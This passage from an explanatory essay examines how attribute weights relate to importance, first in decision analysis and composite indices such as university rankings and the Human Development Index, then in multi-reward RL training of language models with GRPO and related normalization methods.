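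Analysts need more from a method than sensitivity to ranges. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States using four methods: ratio judgements, swing weighting, trade-offs and pricing out, in which people put a money value on a change in each attribute. They kept the ranges fixed and checked whether each person's answers were consistent, whether the methods agreed with one another, and whether the weights matched those of managers at the Department of Energy. Trade-offs, the most range-sensitive method in Fischer's experiments, had the worst internal consistency. Ratio judgements and swing weighting were fairly consistent but matched the managers poorly. Pricing out matched them best, though its weights differed from those of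 the other three methods. The managers knew more about the subject, but their weights were also judgements, so matching them doesn't show that a method's weights are correct.

It is also unclear what the experiments measure. Monat concludes from eight studies that people can't adjust their weights properly, and counts five of six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron in 1991 among the failures. But Baron says that participants in those experiments rated whole options, such as purchases that differed in price and travel time, and the researchers worked out how much of one attribute made up for a loss in the other. These trade-off rates mostly stayed the same when the ranges changed, as the additive objective requires. Anyone who converted them into weights on a min-max scale would have found full adjustment. If Baron's description is right, people can have steady trade-offs and still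 be poor at stating the corresponding weights.

### Fixed global scales

People resist adjusting their weights when the ranges change, so Monat proposes keeping the ranges fixed by using global scales. A local scale runs from the worst to the best of the options at hand, while a global scale runs from a level the person would call terrible to one they would call excellent, based on experience, imagination or hopes. Monat argues that on global scales, people can simply rate importance and leave the ratings fixed.

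Monat's main example is a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. An Accord costs $16,100, a Saturn $16,000 and a Cavalier $15,900, and the Accord is better than the other two on everything except price. On local scales from 0 to 10, the Cavalier gets 10 for price and the Accord gets 0. With unadjusted weights, the Cavalier beats the Accord by 7 to 3 only because it costs $200 less. Full adjustment would cut the weight on price to 0.18, and the Accord would win easily. But with an index of 0.62, which Fischer's study found for swing weighting, the weight on price falls only to 0.51, and the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

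Now suppose the buyer considers $20,000 a terrible price and $12,000 an excellent one. All three cars then score about 5 for price. The fuel economy scale runs from 12 to 35 miles per gallon, and performance and style are already scored out of 10. With the original weights, the Accord now beats the Cavalier by 5.5 to 4.9.

Monat tried both approaches on 42 students and staff, using similar cars priced between $22,900 and $23,100. With global scales and importance ratings, the Accord scored highest for everyone, and the Saturn scored above the Cavalier. With local scales and swing weights, the Accord still scored highest for 41 of the 42, but the Cavalier scored above the Saturn for 6. An experiment with televisions gave a similar result, and one with electric guitars showed little difference. About two thirds of the people in the car experiment preferred rating importance to comparing swings.

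The best evidence for Monat's diagnosis comes from comparing two groups of people, those for whom the two methods agreed and those for whom they didn't. In the car experiment, the median swing weight on price was 0.11 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. A $200 difference hardly seems to deserve a third of the total weight in choosing a $23,000 car, so people in the second group probably rated the importance of price and forgot that the prices differed by only $200.

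The evidence that global scales give better decisions is weaker. Monat designed the experiments around cases where local scales were likely to fail, with one heavily weighted attribute on which the options barely differed. Monat also measured success against a personal view of the right answer, not a separate record of what each participant wanted. The Saturn, for example, cost $100 more than the Cavalier, got one more mile per gallon and scored one point higher for style, but a buyer who would rather have the $100 hasn't made an error.

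Even after the ranges are fixed, the trade-offs implied by the weights still depend on them. In Monat's example, a weight of 0.7 over $8,000 and a weight of 0.1 over 23 miles per gallon imply that each mile per gallon is worth about $50. If the buyer had set the worst price at $60,000 and kept the same weights, each mile per gallon would be worth about $300. A car that costs $1,000 more than its rival and gets ten more miles per gallon would score lower than the rival under the first price range but higher under the second. Participants in the car experiment named worst prices from $22,000 to $60,000 and best prices from $10,000 to $22,000, so differences of this size are realistic.

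In defence, Monat offers a hypothesis for future work: people have these ranges in mind, perhaps unconsciously, when they rate importance. If so, the person who thinks of $60,000 would give price a larger weight, and the implied trade would be much the same. But people would then have to match weights to ranges they have never spelled out, and the experiments show that they struggle to do this even when the ranges are printed on the page.

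The ends of a global scale can also move. One of Monat's colleagues considered 40 cents a terrible price for a gallon of petrol in 1973, and $4.00 a terrible price by 2009. In the example of AI responses, correctness has an obvious global range of 0 to 10 and politeness has one of 0 to 1, which give swings of 4.0 and 1.0. Length has no natural maximum, so its rank depends on the one chosen. On a scale of 0 to 1,000 words, length has a swing of 2.0 and ranks second, but on a scale of 0 to 5,000 words it has a swing of 10 and ranks first. Global scales have a practical advantage, because a ranking based on them won't change each time a new response joins the pool. But someone has to choose the maximum length, and readers of the ranking need to know what it was.

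### Whether the numbers mean more than an order

Both sides of this dispute assume that people who give one attribute 40 points and another 20 mean roughly that the first should get twice the weight. Pöyhönen doubts this. In an experiment that compared five weighting methods over the internet, people's numbers seemed to depend on each method's starting point. SMART starts with 10 for the least important attribute, and a person might then give 20, 40 and 70 to the others. Swing weighting starts with 100 for the most important, and the same person might then give 90, 80 and 70. The order is the same, but the top attribute gets 0.50 of the total weight under SMART and 0.29 under swing weighting.

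Pöyhönen found something similar with words. In the analytic hierarchy process, people choose phrases such as "strongly more important", which the method converts into ratios. People used this phrase in 22% of comparisons on the standard scale, where it means 5 to 1, and in 18% on an alternative scale, where it means 2.33 to 1. People with definite ratios in mind would have chosen stronger phrases on the alternative scale, but few seem to have done so.

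Pöyhönen argues that the failure to adjust to ranges is no surprise if the numbers people give reflect only a ranking. A person who ranks salary above holidays both before and after the range of holidays doubles will give the same numbers both times. Fischer's results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, since weights from swing and trade-off judgements changed by more than half the required amount. That change could be consistent with a pure ranking only if the wider range had led many people to rank holidays above salary.

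Analysts can also ask people only to rank the swings. SMARTER, a later version of SMART, does this and converts the ranks to weights with a fixed formula. With three attributes, the weights are always 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. For the original pool of responses, these are tolerably close to the true shares of 0.53, 0.40 and 0.07. But a change in an attribute's range affects the weights only if it changes the order. Correctness overtakes length once the range of correctness exceeds 4 points. As that range grows from there to 10 points, the weight on correctness stays at 0.61 while its true share rises from about 0.47 to 0.69.

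More precise questions can also produce biased weights. In a 2026 experiment with 336 people, Sun and colleagues found that the weights from the Tradeoff procedure depend on which attribute is the reference in every comparison. Using both the most and the least important attribute as references reduced the bias. Pöyhönen recommends combining methods and showing people where their answers are inconsistent. Pöyhönen also reports that biases shrank as people learned how the method works, though the groups in that experiment were small.

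### Importance without a range

People readily rank attributes without seeing any options. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that they have a plausible set of options in mind and would change their answer only if the world changed enough to alter that set. On this view, a statement such as "price matters most" does describe a swing, but over an unstated range. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on an "intuitive range" and found them no better than weights based on explicit ranges. Monat replies that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the ends of their own global scales. Monat did ask, but didn't check the resulting weights against people's choices, so the question is still open.

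Parnell and Trainor separate importance from range differently, using a swing weight matrix. The columns show how important an attribute is to the decision, the rows show how much it varies, and attributes high on both get the largest weights. The US Army used the matrix in a 2005 study that compared about 100 installations to decide which bases to close. Parnell and Trainor write that importance weights have no mathematical definition, so each study has to define the columns for itself. This took three experienced analysts several hours for the Army study. Their definition of importance is a convention specific to that study and wouldn't carry over to a different decision.

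The definition of a trade-off rate doesn't include the attributes' ranges. In the formula, a point of correctness compensates for 200 words however many responses the pool contains. Baron argues that preferences should work this way too, because an outcome's value lies in the goals it achieves, and those depend on what happens, not on what else was available. There are exceptions. Forty marks in an exam may be good or bad depending on everyone else's marks, and an $80 prize can disappoint someone who hoped for $160.

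People's actual trade-offs are less stable than this argument suggests. Barbara Mellers and Alan Cooke found in 1994 that trade-offs shifted with the range even for plain quantities such as an apartment's distance from campus. Baron found that they also shift with the size of the amounts involved. In a survey, 53 people would pay about $16 extra for a $90 CD player to save an hour of travel, but about $29 extra for a $270 television to save the same hour. An earlier study of car safety devices, which Baron cites, found that people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, so the implied price per unit of risk reduction was 60% lower for the larger cut.

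Baron and Joshua Greene had some success with a question that mentions no ranges. They asked people to name an amount of one attribute and an amount of another that would be equally valuable, such as an increase in taxes and a percentage loss of land for national parks. The answers were more sensitive to quantity than answers to questions that fixed one of the amounts. But they are still trade-off rates, so they don't rank taxes and parkland by importance.

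Ranking attributes by importance without relying on units or ranges requires giving up the weighted sum. Outranking methods, which Pöyhönen mentions as an alternative, compare options in pairs. In the simplest version, each attribute has a fixed number of votes, which go to whichever option is better on that attribute. If correctness has five votes and length has three, correctness matters more in a sense that doesn't depend on their units (points for correctness, words for length). But a one-point lead in correctness earns the same five votes as a four-point lead.

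## Spread and correlation: a weight is not a share of influence

A swing depends only on an attribute's best and worst levels, but its influence depends on the scores of every option in the set. Knowing the exact weights isn't enough to tell which attribute accounts for most of the differences in the total, because that also depends on how widely each attribute's scores spread and how the attributes vary together.

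### From weights to variance

A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which an option lies above or below the average:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Switching to z-scores makes one standard deviation the unit of every attribute, so each weight becomes w × standard deviation. In the original pool of AI responses, length had a larger swing than correctness, 1.6 against 1.2. But suppose most of the responses have close to 450 words, so that length has a standard deviation of 100 words, while correctness has one of 1 point. The weights on the z-scores are then 0.4 for correctness and −0.2 for length, which puts correctness first. (Politeness barely varies in the pool, so the calculations below leave it out.)

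For a weighted sum y of two attributes, the variance is

V(y) = w₁²V(x₁) + w₂²V(x₂) + 2w₁w₂Cov(x₁, x₂)

The covariance, Cov, is the correlation between the two attributes times both their standard deviations. With more attributes, the formula has one covariance term for every pair. If correctness and length are uncorrelated, the variance is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and correctness accounts for 80% of it. The z-score weight on correctness is twice the size of the weight on length, but its share of the variance is four times as large because the formula squares the weights.

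Longer responses are often more correct, though. With a correlation of 0.75, the last term is −0.12 and the variance falls to 0.08. That term belongs to both attributes, and there is more than one way to divide it. Stanley and Wang proposed one in 1968, the effective weight:

effective weight of attribute i = Cov(wᵢxᵢ, y) / V(y)

This gives each attribute its own squared term and half of each term it shares with another attribute. Correctness gets (0.16 − 0.06) / 0.08 = 1.25, and length gets (0.04 − 0.06) / 0.08 = −0.25. Effective weights always add up to one, but a negative weight is hard to interpret as a share.

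Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, reject effective weights for this reason, and also because covariances capture only straight-line relationships. They prefer the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

S = V(E[y | x]) / V(y)

E[y | x] is the average total among options with the same score x. To calculate the ratio, a researcher groups the options by their score on one attribute, averages the totals in each group, and divides the variance of these averages by the variance of all the totals. In practice, few options share exactly the same score, so Paruolo and colleagues draw a smooth curve through a plot of the total against the attribute and use the heights of the curve instead of the group averages. An S of 0.8 means the variance of the total would be 80% smaller, on average, among options with the same score on that attribute. S compares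 existing options, so it doesn't measure the causal effect of changing an option's score.

When the curve is a straight line, the correlation ratio equals the squared correlation between the attribute and the total. In the pool of responses, this is 0.78 for correctness and 0.13 for length. The ratios don't have to add up to one, and their sum can be much larger when attributes rise together. The squared correlation also hides the penalty on length, which the negative effective weight showed. Although the objective subtracts points for length, longer responses in this pool have higher totals on average because they are more correct.

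### The dean's index

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the effects of spread and correlation with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally in judging faculty. The dean averages three indicators (the field's usual word for attributes), so each has a weight of 1/3.

First suppose the indicators are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others have a variance of 1. The variance of the average is (7 + 1 + 1) / 9 = 1. Publications supply 7/9 of it, so their squared correlation with the total is 0.778, while teaching and administration get 1/9 each, or 0.111. (Paruolo and colleagues print 0.016 for these two. This must be a slip, since by their own formula the squared correlations of uncorrelated indicators add up to one.)

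The dean can solve this problem by converting the indicators to z-scores. Min-max scaling is more common in published indices, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because two indicators that both run from 0 to 1 can still have different variances.

Now suppose all three variances are 1, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The variance of the average is (3 + 2 × 0.7) / 9 = 4.4/9. The squared correlation with the average is 1/4.4 = 0.227 for publications and 1.7²/4.4 = 0.657 for each of the other two. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a faculty member complaining that the dean values teaching about three times as much as publications. But the effective weight of teaching is only 1.7 times that of publications, 0.386 against 0.227.

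The complaint describes the ranking fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what the faculty member should do. Raising either indicator by one standard deviation adds the same amount to the average. Teaching has more influence on the ranking because the people who teach most also tend to do the most administration. Someone who took on more teaching but no more administration would get credit only for the teaching.

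### Six published indices

Paruolo and colleagues then examined six indices that rank universities or countries. In each, they divided each indicator's weight and correlation ratio by those of the indicator with the largest weight, and compared the two results. They call the largest difference the maximal discrepancy. In the 2009 Human Development Index, for example, school enrolment had a third of the weight of GDP per capita but 96% of its correlation ratio, a difference of 0.63.

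| Index | Pair with the largest gap | Declared weights | Correlation ratios | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Articles in *Nature* and *Science*; performance adjusted for size | 0.20; 0.10 | 0.88; 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Academics' opinions; recruiters' opinions | 0.40; 0.10 | 0.81; 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | GDP per capita; school enrolment | 0.33; 0.11 | 0.84; 0.81 | 0.63 |
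| Human Development Index, 2010 | Income; life expectancy | 0.33; 0.33 | 0.90; 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | Rule of law; human development | 0.20; 0.20 | 0.76; 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources; sustainable world | 0.29; 0.29 | 0.64; 0.06 | 0.91 |

Some results reverse the order of the declared weights. In the Times Higher Education ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had twice the weight of recruiters' opinions, but its correlation ratio was 0.21, compared with 0.54 for recruiters' opinions. In the Sustainable Society Index, some components had negative correlations with one another, as low as −0.62, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on another. One of the two most heavily weighted components had almost no relationship with the total.

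In the 2009 Human Development Index, by contrast, the four indicators were so strongly correlated, 0.74 on average, that each ranked countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call its weights "little more than cosmetic". The 2010 version did much better, but not because it multiplied its three components instead of adding them. A plain average of the same components would have been balanced too.

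The gap is an imperfect measure because it compares weights with a quantity that depends on their squares. Two uncorrelated z-scores with weights of 2 and 1 would have a gap of 0.25 even though neither spread nor correlation had distorted anything. This doesn't explain the results in the table, because three of the pairs have equal weights, and for the other three, comparing the correlation ratios with squared weights would make the gap larger.

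More seriously, the result for the 2009 Human Development Index depends on choosing the correlation ratio. If the index's four indicators had equal variances and every correlation were 0.74, the effective weights would be 0.34 for GDP and 0.10 for enrolment, almost exactly the declared ones. An attribute's effective weight has its declared weight as a factor, so an attribute with no weight gets no influence. The correlation ratio measures only how well an attribute predicts the total, so the ratio for enrolment also reflects the wealth and long lives of countries where most children go to school.

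Shapley effects are another way to divide the variance. An attribute's Shapley effect is the extra variance it explains, averaged over every order in which the attributes could enter the calculation, and the effects add up to one. But *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) shows that a variable that isn't in the formula can have a positive Shapley effect if it is correlated with one that is.

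Equal weights don't produce equal influence in AI evaluation either. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, find this in rubrics, where the gap between a judge's scores for passes and failures is wider on some criteria than on others. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, combines seven equally weighted scores using a harmonic mean, in which the lowest scores matter most. It reports average "effective weights" as high as 0.29, about twice an equal share, but uses the term differently, to mean how strongly the total responds to a small change in each score.

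### The inverse problem

If weights don't produce the intended influence, a designer could try to work backwards from the influence to the weights. Paruolo and colleagues call this the inverse problem, and they solve it exactly for straight-line relationships. For z-scores, the weights must be proportional to

R⁻¹t

where R is the table of correlations between the attributes and t lists the square roots of the intended influences. Multiplying the weights by R gives each attribute's covariance with the total, so multiplying by the inverse of R undoes this. There is only one solution once the weights have to sum to one, and some of them may be negative.

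Suppose the dean wants publications and teaching each to have four times the influence of administration, so the numbers in t are 2, 2 and 1. With the correlation of 0.7, the weights are 0.53 for publications, 0.68 for teaching and −0.21 for administration. Even with a weight of zero, administration would have 0.7² = 0.49 times the influence of teaching, because the same people do both. To reduce this to a quarter, the dean has to take points away for administrative work.

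Paruolo and colleagues applied the formula to the five indices in the table that use weighted averages. Four would have needed at least one negative weight to match the declared importance. Only the Sustainable Society Index would not, but its two components meant to be equally important would have needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, extended the method to curved relationships by using a computer to search for the weights. They also split each attribute's influence into a part that comes from its correlation with the other attributes and a part that doesn't. To measure the second part, they predicted the attribute from all the others and calculated how much of the total's variance the prediction errors account for.

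In the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining, correlation with the other components accounted for most of each component's influence. Reporting practices had a weight of 0.4 and the other three components had 0.2 each, but the correlation ratios, scaled to sum to one, were 0.30 for reporting practices and 0.28 for safeguards and quality controls. Becker and colleagues found weights that produced the declared importance, but the weight on safeguards was −0.46, so a country would lose points for having better ones. When they ruled out negative weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices and the influences still missed their targets. South Africa fell 31 places under these weights.

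Becker and colleagues infer that the index could drop the other three components, since reporting practices are correlated with them and so already capture their information. That works only if the components are interchangeable signs of one underlying quality. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this case from one in which the indicators together define what the index measures, so that removing any of them changes what is being measured. If the index dropped safeguards, a government could weaken them without lowering its score.

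The inverse problem is much easier when correlations are weak. For an index of how well landscapes retain water, Becker and colleagues found positive weights between 0.10 and 0.29 that gave all five attributes equal influence. They suggest using such weights to diagnose an index rather than applying them blindly. The Global Innovation Index is adjusted for influence, but only by giving each indicator a coefficient of 0.5 or 1. A coefficient of 0.5 doesn't mean that the indicator is half as important.

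### Purely analytic composites

In *Purely analytic composites*, Beauducel and Kock (2026) propose a method that always produces the intended influence. The designer chooses weights W, converts the attributes to z-scores, multiplies them by R⁻¹W and rescales the total to a variance of one. Each attribute's correlation with the total is then exactly proportional to its intended weight. Because the squared correlations are proportional to the squared weights, a designer who wants one attribute to have twice the squared correlation of another would enter weights of √2 and 1.

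Beauducel and Kock tested this on simulated data with five attributes, three with a weight of 1 and two with a weight of 2. The last two should have had four times the squared correlation of the others. An ordinary weighted sum achieved this when the correlations between attributes hardly varied, but not when they varied widely, while the new method achieved it every time. (Uniform correlations aren't enough on their own. If every pair of attributes had a correlation of 0.5, the ordinary sum would give a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 4.)

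They argue that when a designer has good theoretical reasons for a set of weights, it is hard to justify letting the data distort them. They suggest applying the method to investment funds, where variance is a standard measure of risk. Suppose a fund holds 60% shares and 40% bonds, with standard deviations of 15% and 5% and no correlation. Shares then account for about 95% of the fund's variance, which may surprise an investor who expected 60%.

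The method has drawbacks that Beauducel and Kock don't discuss. Their formula gives the same weights as Paruolo and colleagues' inverse formula, apart from the overall scale, so it produces negative weights in the same cases. The dean would still have to penalize administrative work, and a fund would have to sell some assets short.

Choosing weights to equalize influence also makes the trade-off rates depend on the data. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the dean must weight publications 1.7 times as heavily as teaching to give all three indicators equal influence. If the correlation falls to 0.2 the following year, the ratio falls to 1.2. Two people whose work hasn't changed could swap places in the ranking because their colleagues have started to divide teaching and administration differently.

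### Weights as trade-off rates

The weights in these indices are still correct as trade-off rates, and Paruolo and colleagues call them "measures of substitutability". A dean who thinks one standard deviation in teaching should make up for one in publications should use equal weights, whatever the correlations. If the university then hires ten unusually prolific researchers, publications will probably gain influence, but the dean has no reason to change the weights. On this view, the mistake is reading the weights as shares of influence.

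Index developers often encourage readers to treat weights as measures of importance. Paruolo and colleagues describe a common procedure in which experts divide 100 tokens among the indicators, giving more to the important ones. Nobody asks the experts whether they mean trade-offs or influence, so there is no way to tell afterwards whether the weights match what they meant. Paruolo and colleagues recommend that developers publish the measured influence of each indicator and not present the weights as importance. They also suggest replacing the weighted average with an outranking method.

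Decision analysts have found the same problem with individual choices. In *A careful look at the importance of criteria and weights*, Korhonen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2013) asked people which of two criteria was more important and had them choose between pairs of options. The researchers fitted weights to the choices and looked for a general way to scale the criteria so that the more important one would get the larger weight. They concluded that there is reason to doubt the common belief that the sizes of weights reflect importance.

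In an experiment with apartments described by four criteria, Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius (2019, *Judgments of importance revisited*) found that judgements such as "rent is more important than apartment size" matched impact, which is a weight multiplied by a measure of spread, better than they matched the weights. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people barely adjusted their weights to new ranges, unless people have a familiar set of options in mind, as Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested.

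The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) worked best as a measure of spread. It suits rent and floor area, which have a natural zero, but it would suit correctness scores less well, because adding 5 points to every score would shrink the coefficient without changing any choice.

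## Weights when the objective is optimized: normalization, judge scores and difficulty

When developers train a model on a weighted objective, the model learns to write responses that score higher, whereas ranking flats, countries or AI responses leaves them unchanged. In training, the effect of a weight therefore also depends on how the algorithm rescales the scores and how easily the model can improve on each attribute.

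### How GRPO uses the weights

Developers who train language models call each attribute score a reward. Many of them use an algorithm from 2024 called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the usual way of applying it to several rewards:

1. Give the model a prompt and have it write a group of responses, typically between 4 and 16.
2. Score each response on every reward, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.
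3. Subtract the group's average total from each response's total.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the totals in the group. The result is the response's advantage.
5. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the responses with positive advantages and less likely to produce those with negative ones. A larger advantage produces a stronger push, up to a limit.

Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a maths problem. The correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a weight of 1. The length reward is 1 for a response within a set limit and 0 for a longer one, with a weight of 0.5. Seven responses are correct and within the limit, so they score 1.5 each. One is correct but too long and scores 1.0, and eight are wrong but within the limit and score 0.5 each. The average score is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so the three groups have advantages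 of 1.06, 0.06 and −0.94.

Step 4 divides every total in the group by the same number, so a correct answer is still worth twice as much as staying within the limit. Doubling both weights would change nothing, because the standard deviation would double too. Within a group, the weights in GRPO therefore act as trade-off rates between the raw rewards.

Raw rewards with equal weights can still have very different ranges. In one common test, a model learns to call software tools, with a correctness reward that runs from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1, so the range for correctness is six times as large. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) found that a small model trained this way with GRPO didn't start to improve its format until about the 25th training step.

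### Normalizing each reward first

GDPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses a different order of operations. It converts each reward to z-scores within the group, multiplies these by the weights and adds them up. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their proportions.

GDPO is designed to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses and two equally weighted pass-fail rewards, and the first response fails both. If the second passes one, both methods give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If it passes both, GRPO's advantages stay the same, while GDPO's double to −1.41 and 1.41.

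The change of order also affects what the weights mean. For the group of 16 responses, the two methods give these advantages:

| Response | Number in group | Weighted total | GRPO | GDPO, before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 7 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | 1.0 | 0.06 | −0.91 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 8 | 0.5 | −0.94 | −0.84 |

GRPO very slightly encourages the response that is correct but too long. GDPO discourages it more than it discourages the wrong answers, even though correctness has a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5. Only one of the 16 responses broke the limit, so the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.52 for correctness. GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, which makes staying within the limit worth 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.0 and a correct answer worth 1 / 0.52 = 1.9.

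If half of the responses had broken the limit, the two standard deviations would be equal and a correct answer would again be worth twice as much as staying within the limit. A weight in GDPO applies per standard deviation, and the standard deviations change from one prompt to the next and as the model learns. The trade-off rate between correctness and length therefore changes too, even though the designer's two weights stay the same.

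GRPO preserves the designer's trade-offs more closely within a group, but that doesn't guarantee a better model. On tool calling, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it followed the format more often with GDPO.

### Weights that cancel

With per-reward normalization, it matters whether a designer applies the weights before or after it. Multiplying a reward r by a positive weight w also multiplies its mean and standard deviation by w, so normalizing it gives

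(w × r − w × mean) / (w × standard deviation) = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The weight has disappeared. A weight applied afterwards gives w × (r − mean) / standard deviation and survives.

Normalization cancelled the weights in experiments by Montero and colleagues, who trained models on rubrics with 5 to 17 criteria. Each criterion had a priority label with a weight, such as 1.0 for "essential" or 0.3 for "optional". The standard version of their method multiplied each pass-fail score by its weight before normalizing. A pass on an optional criterion therefore scored 0.3 instead of 1, but normalization removed the difference. They point this out for pass-fail criteria, though the algebra holds for any reward. The cancellation isn't quite exact, because programmers usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Someone who read only the list of weights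 would think essential criteria counted more than three times as much as optional ones, when they counted almost the same.

Montero and colleagues also applied the weights after normalization and tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with its own scoring rubrics. With GDPO, the weights raised the best score during training only slightly, from 0.198 to 0.213, but raised the final score a lot, from 0.026 to 0.213. With RVPO, their own method, which replaces the average of the normalized rewards with a soft minimum, the weights lowered the best score from 0.230 to at most 0.201. Each setting had only one training run, and final scores in this setup vary a lot between runs, so these comparisons are weak evidence about whether the priority labels were good.

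### How widely and how often a reward varies

In GRPO, the standard deviation in step 4 depends on the variances and covariances of all the rewards. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and three rewards, in which the third reward varies on a much larger scale than the others. Its variance is 14.17, which is 91.1% of the total reward's variance of 15.55.

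That figure describes the number GRPO divides by. Dividing scales all of the group's advantages by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance between the rewards. The third reward accounts for most of the differences between these four responses, but only because of its raw scale and weight.

Hu and colleagues replace the covariances in the denominator with correlations, so a reward's scale no longer affects it. In the example, the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32, which makes every advantage 1.7 times as large without changing their proportions. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of a set of programming problems when trained this way, and 15.8% when trained with GRPO. The method doesn't change the direction of each group's update, so the gain must come from changes in the updates' size, both overall and relative to each other across prompts.

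A prompt's difficulty can cancel a weight even in GRPO. If a problem is so hard that all 16 responses are wrong, only the length reward varies, so the differences between the totals and their standard deviation are both proportional to the length weight. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight, as in per-reward normalization, and a length weight of 0.25 pushes the model towards short answers as hard as a weight of 1.0. On problems where correctness also varies, the smaller weight does reduce the push. The effect of changing the length weight therefore depends on the mix of problems.

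Leaving out the division would avoid this. But when Liu and colleagues tried it on the tool-calling task, their smaller model got the output format right 0% of the time, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO. One possible reason is that the division had been amplifying the small format reward in groups where nothing else varied.

Per-reward normalization has a related problem, which Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, analyse. A reward can teach the model something only in a group where some responses score higher than others. They call such a group active, and call the share of active groups the reward's density. If a response passes with probability p, a group of G responses is active with probability

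1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With groups of four, a reward that half of the responses pass is active in about 88% of groups. A very difficult reward that only 2% pass is active in about 8% of groups, and so is a reward that the model has nearly mastered and 98% pass.

Zheng and colleagues measure a reward's total signal as the sum of its squared advantages across the batch. After normalization, each active group contributes G − 1, so the total is proportional to the density. In a batch of 100 prompts with G = 4, the first reward has 88 active groups and a total of 88 × 3 = 264, while the second has 8 active groups and a total of 8 × 3 = 24, although both have the same weight. The total scales with the square of the weight, so the rarer reward would need √(264/24) ≈ 3.3 times the weight of the first to match its total.

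Their method, DARA, calculates a correction like this for every batch and caps it. In its main version, the correction applies only to positive advantages, because amplifying negative ones can work against other rewards. On tool calling, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 training steps with DARA, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. The format reward also rose sooner with larger groups, even when the total number of responses stayed the same. The analysis predicts this, because larger groups are more likely to contain both passes and failures.

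Adding a reward can weaken the effect of the others even if their weights don't change. When Zheng and colleagues added a third reward for keeping the model's reasoning to 16 words, average format compliance under GDPO fell from 97.1% to 94.4%. With the version of DARA that also amplifies negative advantages, it fell only from 97.6% to 97.4%.

DARA's weights are poor measures of importance, and Zheng and colleagues don't present them as such. A weight of 3.3 reflects how rarely a reward varies compared with the one that varies most often. As the model masters a skill, the reward for that skill varies less, so its DARA weight tends to rise just when further practice is least useful.

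### An experiment with the length weight

Liu and colleagues tested whether changing a weight changes a model's priorities. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on competition mathematics. The correctness reward was 1 for a right answer, and the length reward was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

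Halving the weight on length had little effect on how often responses were too long on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. If the weight measured priority, the effect should have been noticeable. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 changed the share of overlong responses by 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 changed the share by 0.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. Violations didn't consistently increase between 0.75 and 0.5. They clearly rose only at 0.25, on AIME for both methods and on an easier set of problems for GDPO.

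Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since staying under 4,000 tokens is much easier to learn than solving harder problems. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness dropped at first. They conclude that the weight on the easier reward has the intended effect only if it is small enough to offset the gap in difficulty.

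The AIME results show how large that gap is. Before training, the model got 55.4% of its answers right and kept 14.4% of its responses within the limit. After GRPO with equal weights, it got 50.2% right and kept 97.9% within the limit. With a length weight of w, the average total is 0.554 + 0.144w before training and 0.502 + 0.979w after it. The trained model has the higher total whenever w is above about 0.06, so halving the weight, or even cutting it to 0.25, still rewards the small loss of accuracy for the large gain in compliance.

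This comparison covers only two models, and individual problems differ. On a single problem, a short answer has the higher expected total when the length weight exceeds the accuracy lost by shortening it. Problems where a short answer lowers accuracy by more than 50 percentage points are probably rare, which would explain why the first two cuts had so little effect. Drops of more than 25 points should be more common.

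### Rewarding length only for correct answers

Liu and colleagues then changed the length reward so that a response earned it only if the answer was also correct. With both weights at 1, the shares of correct and overlong answers on AIME were:

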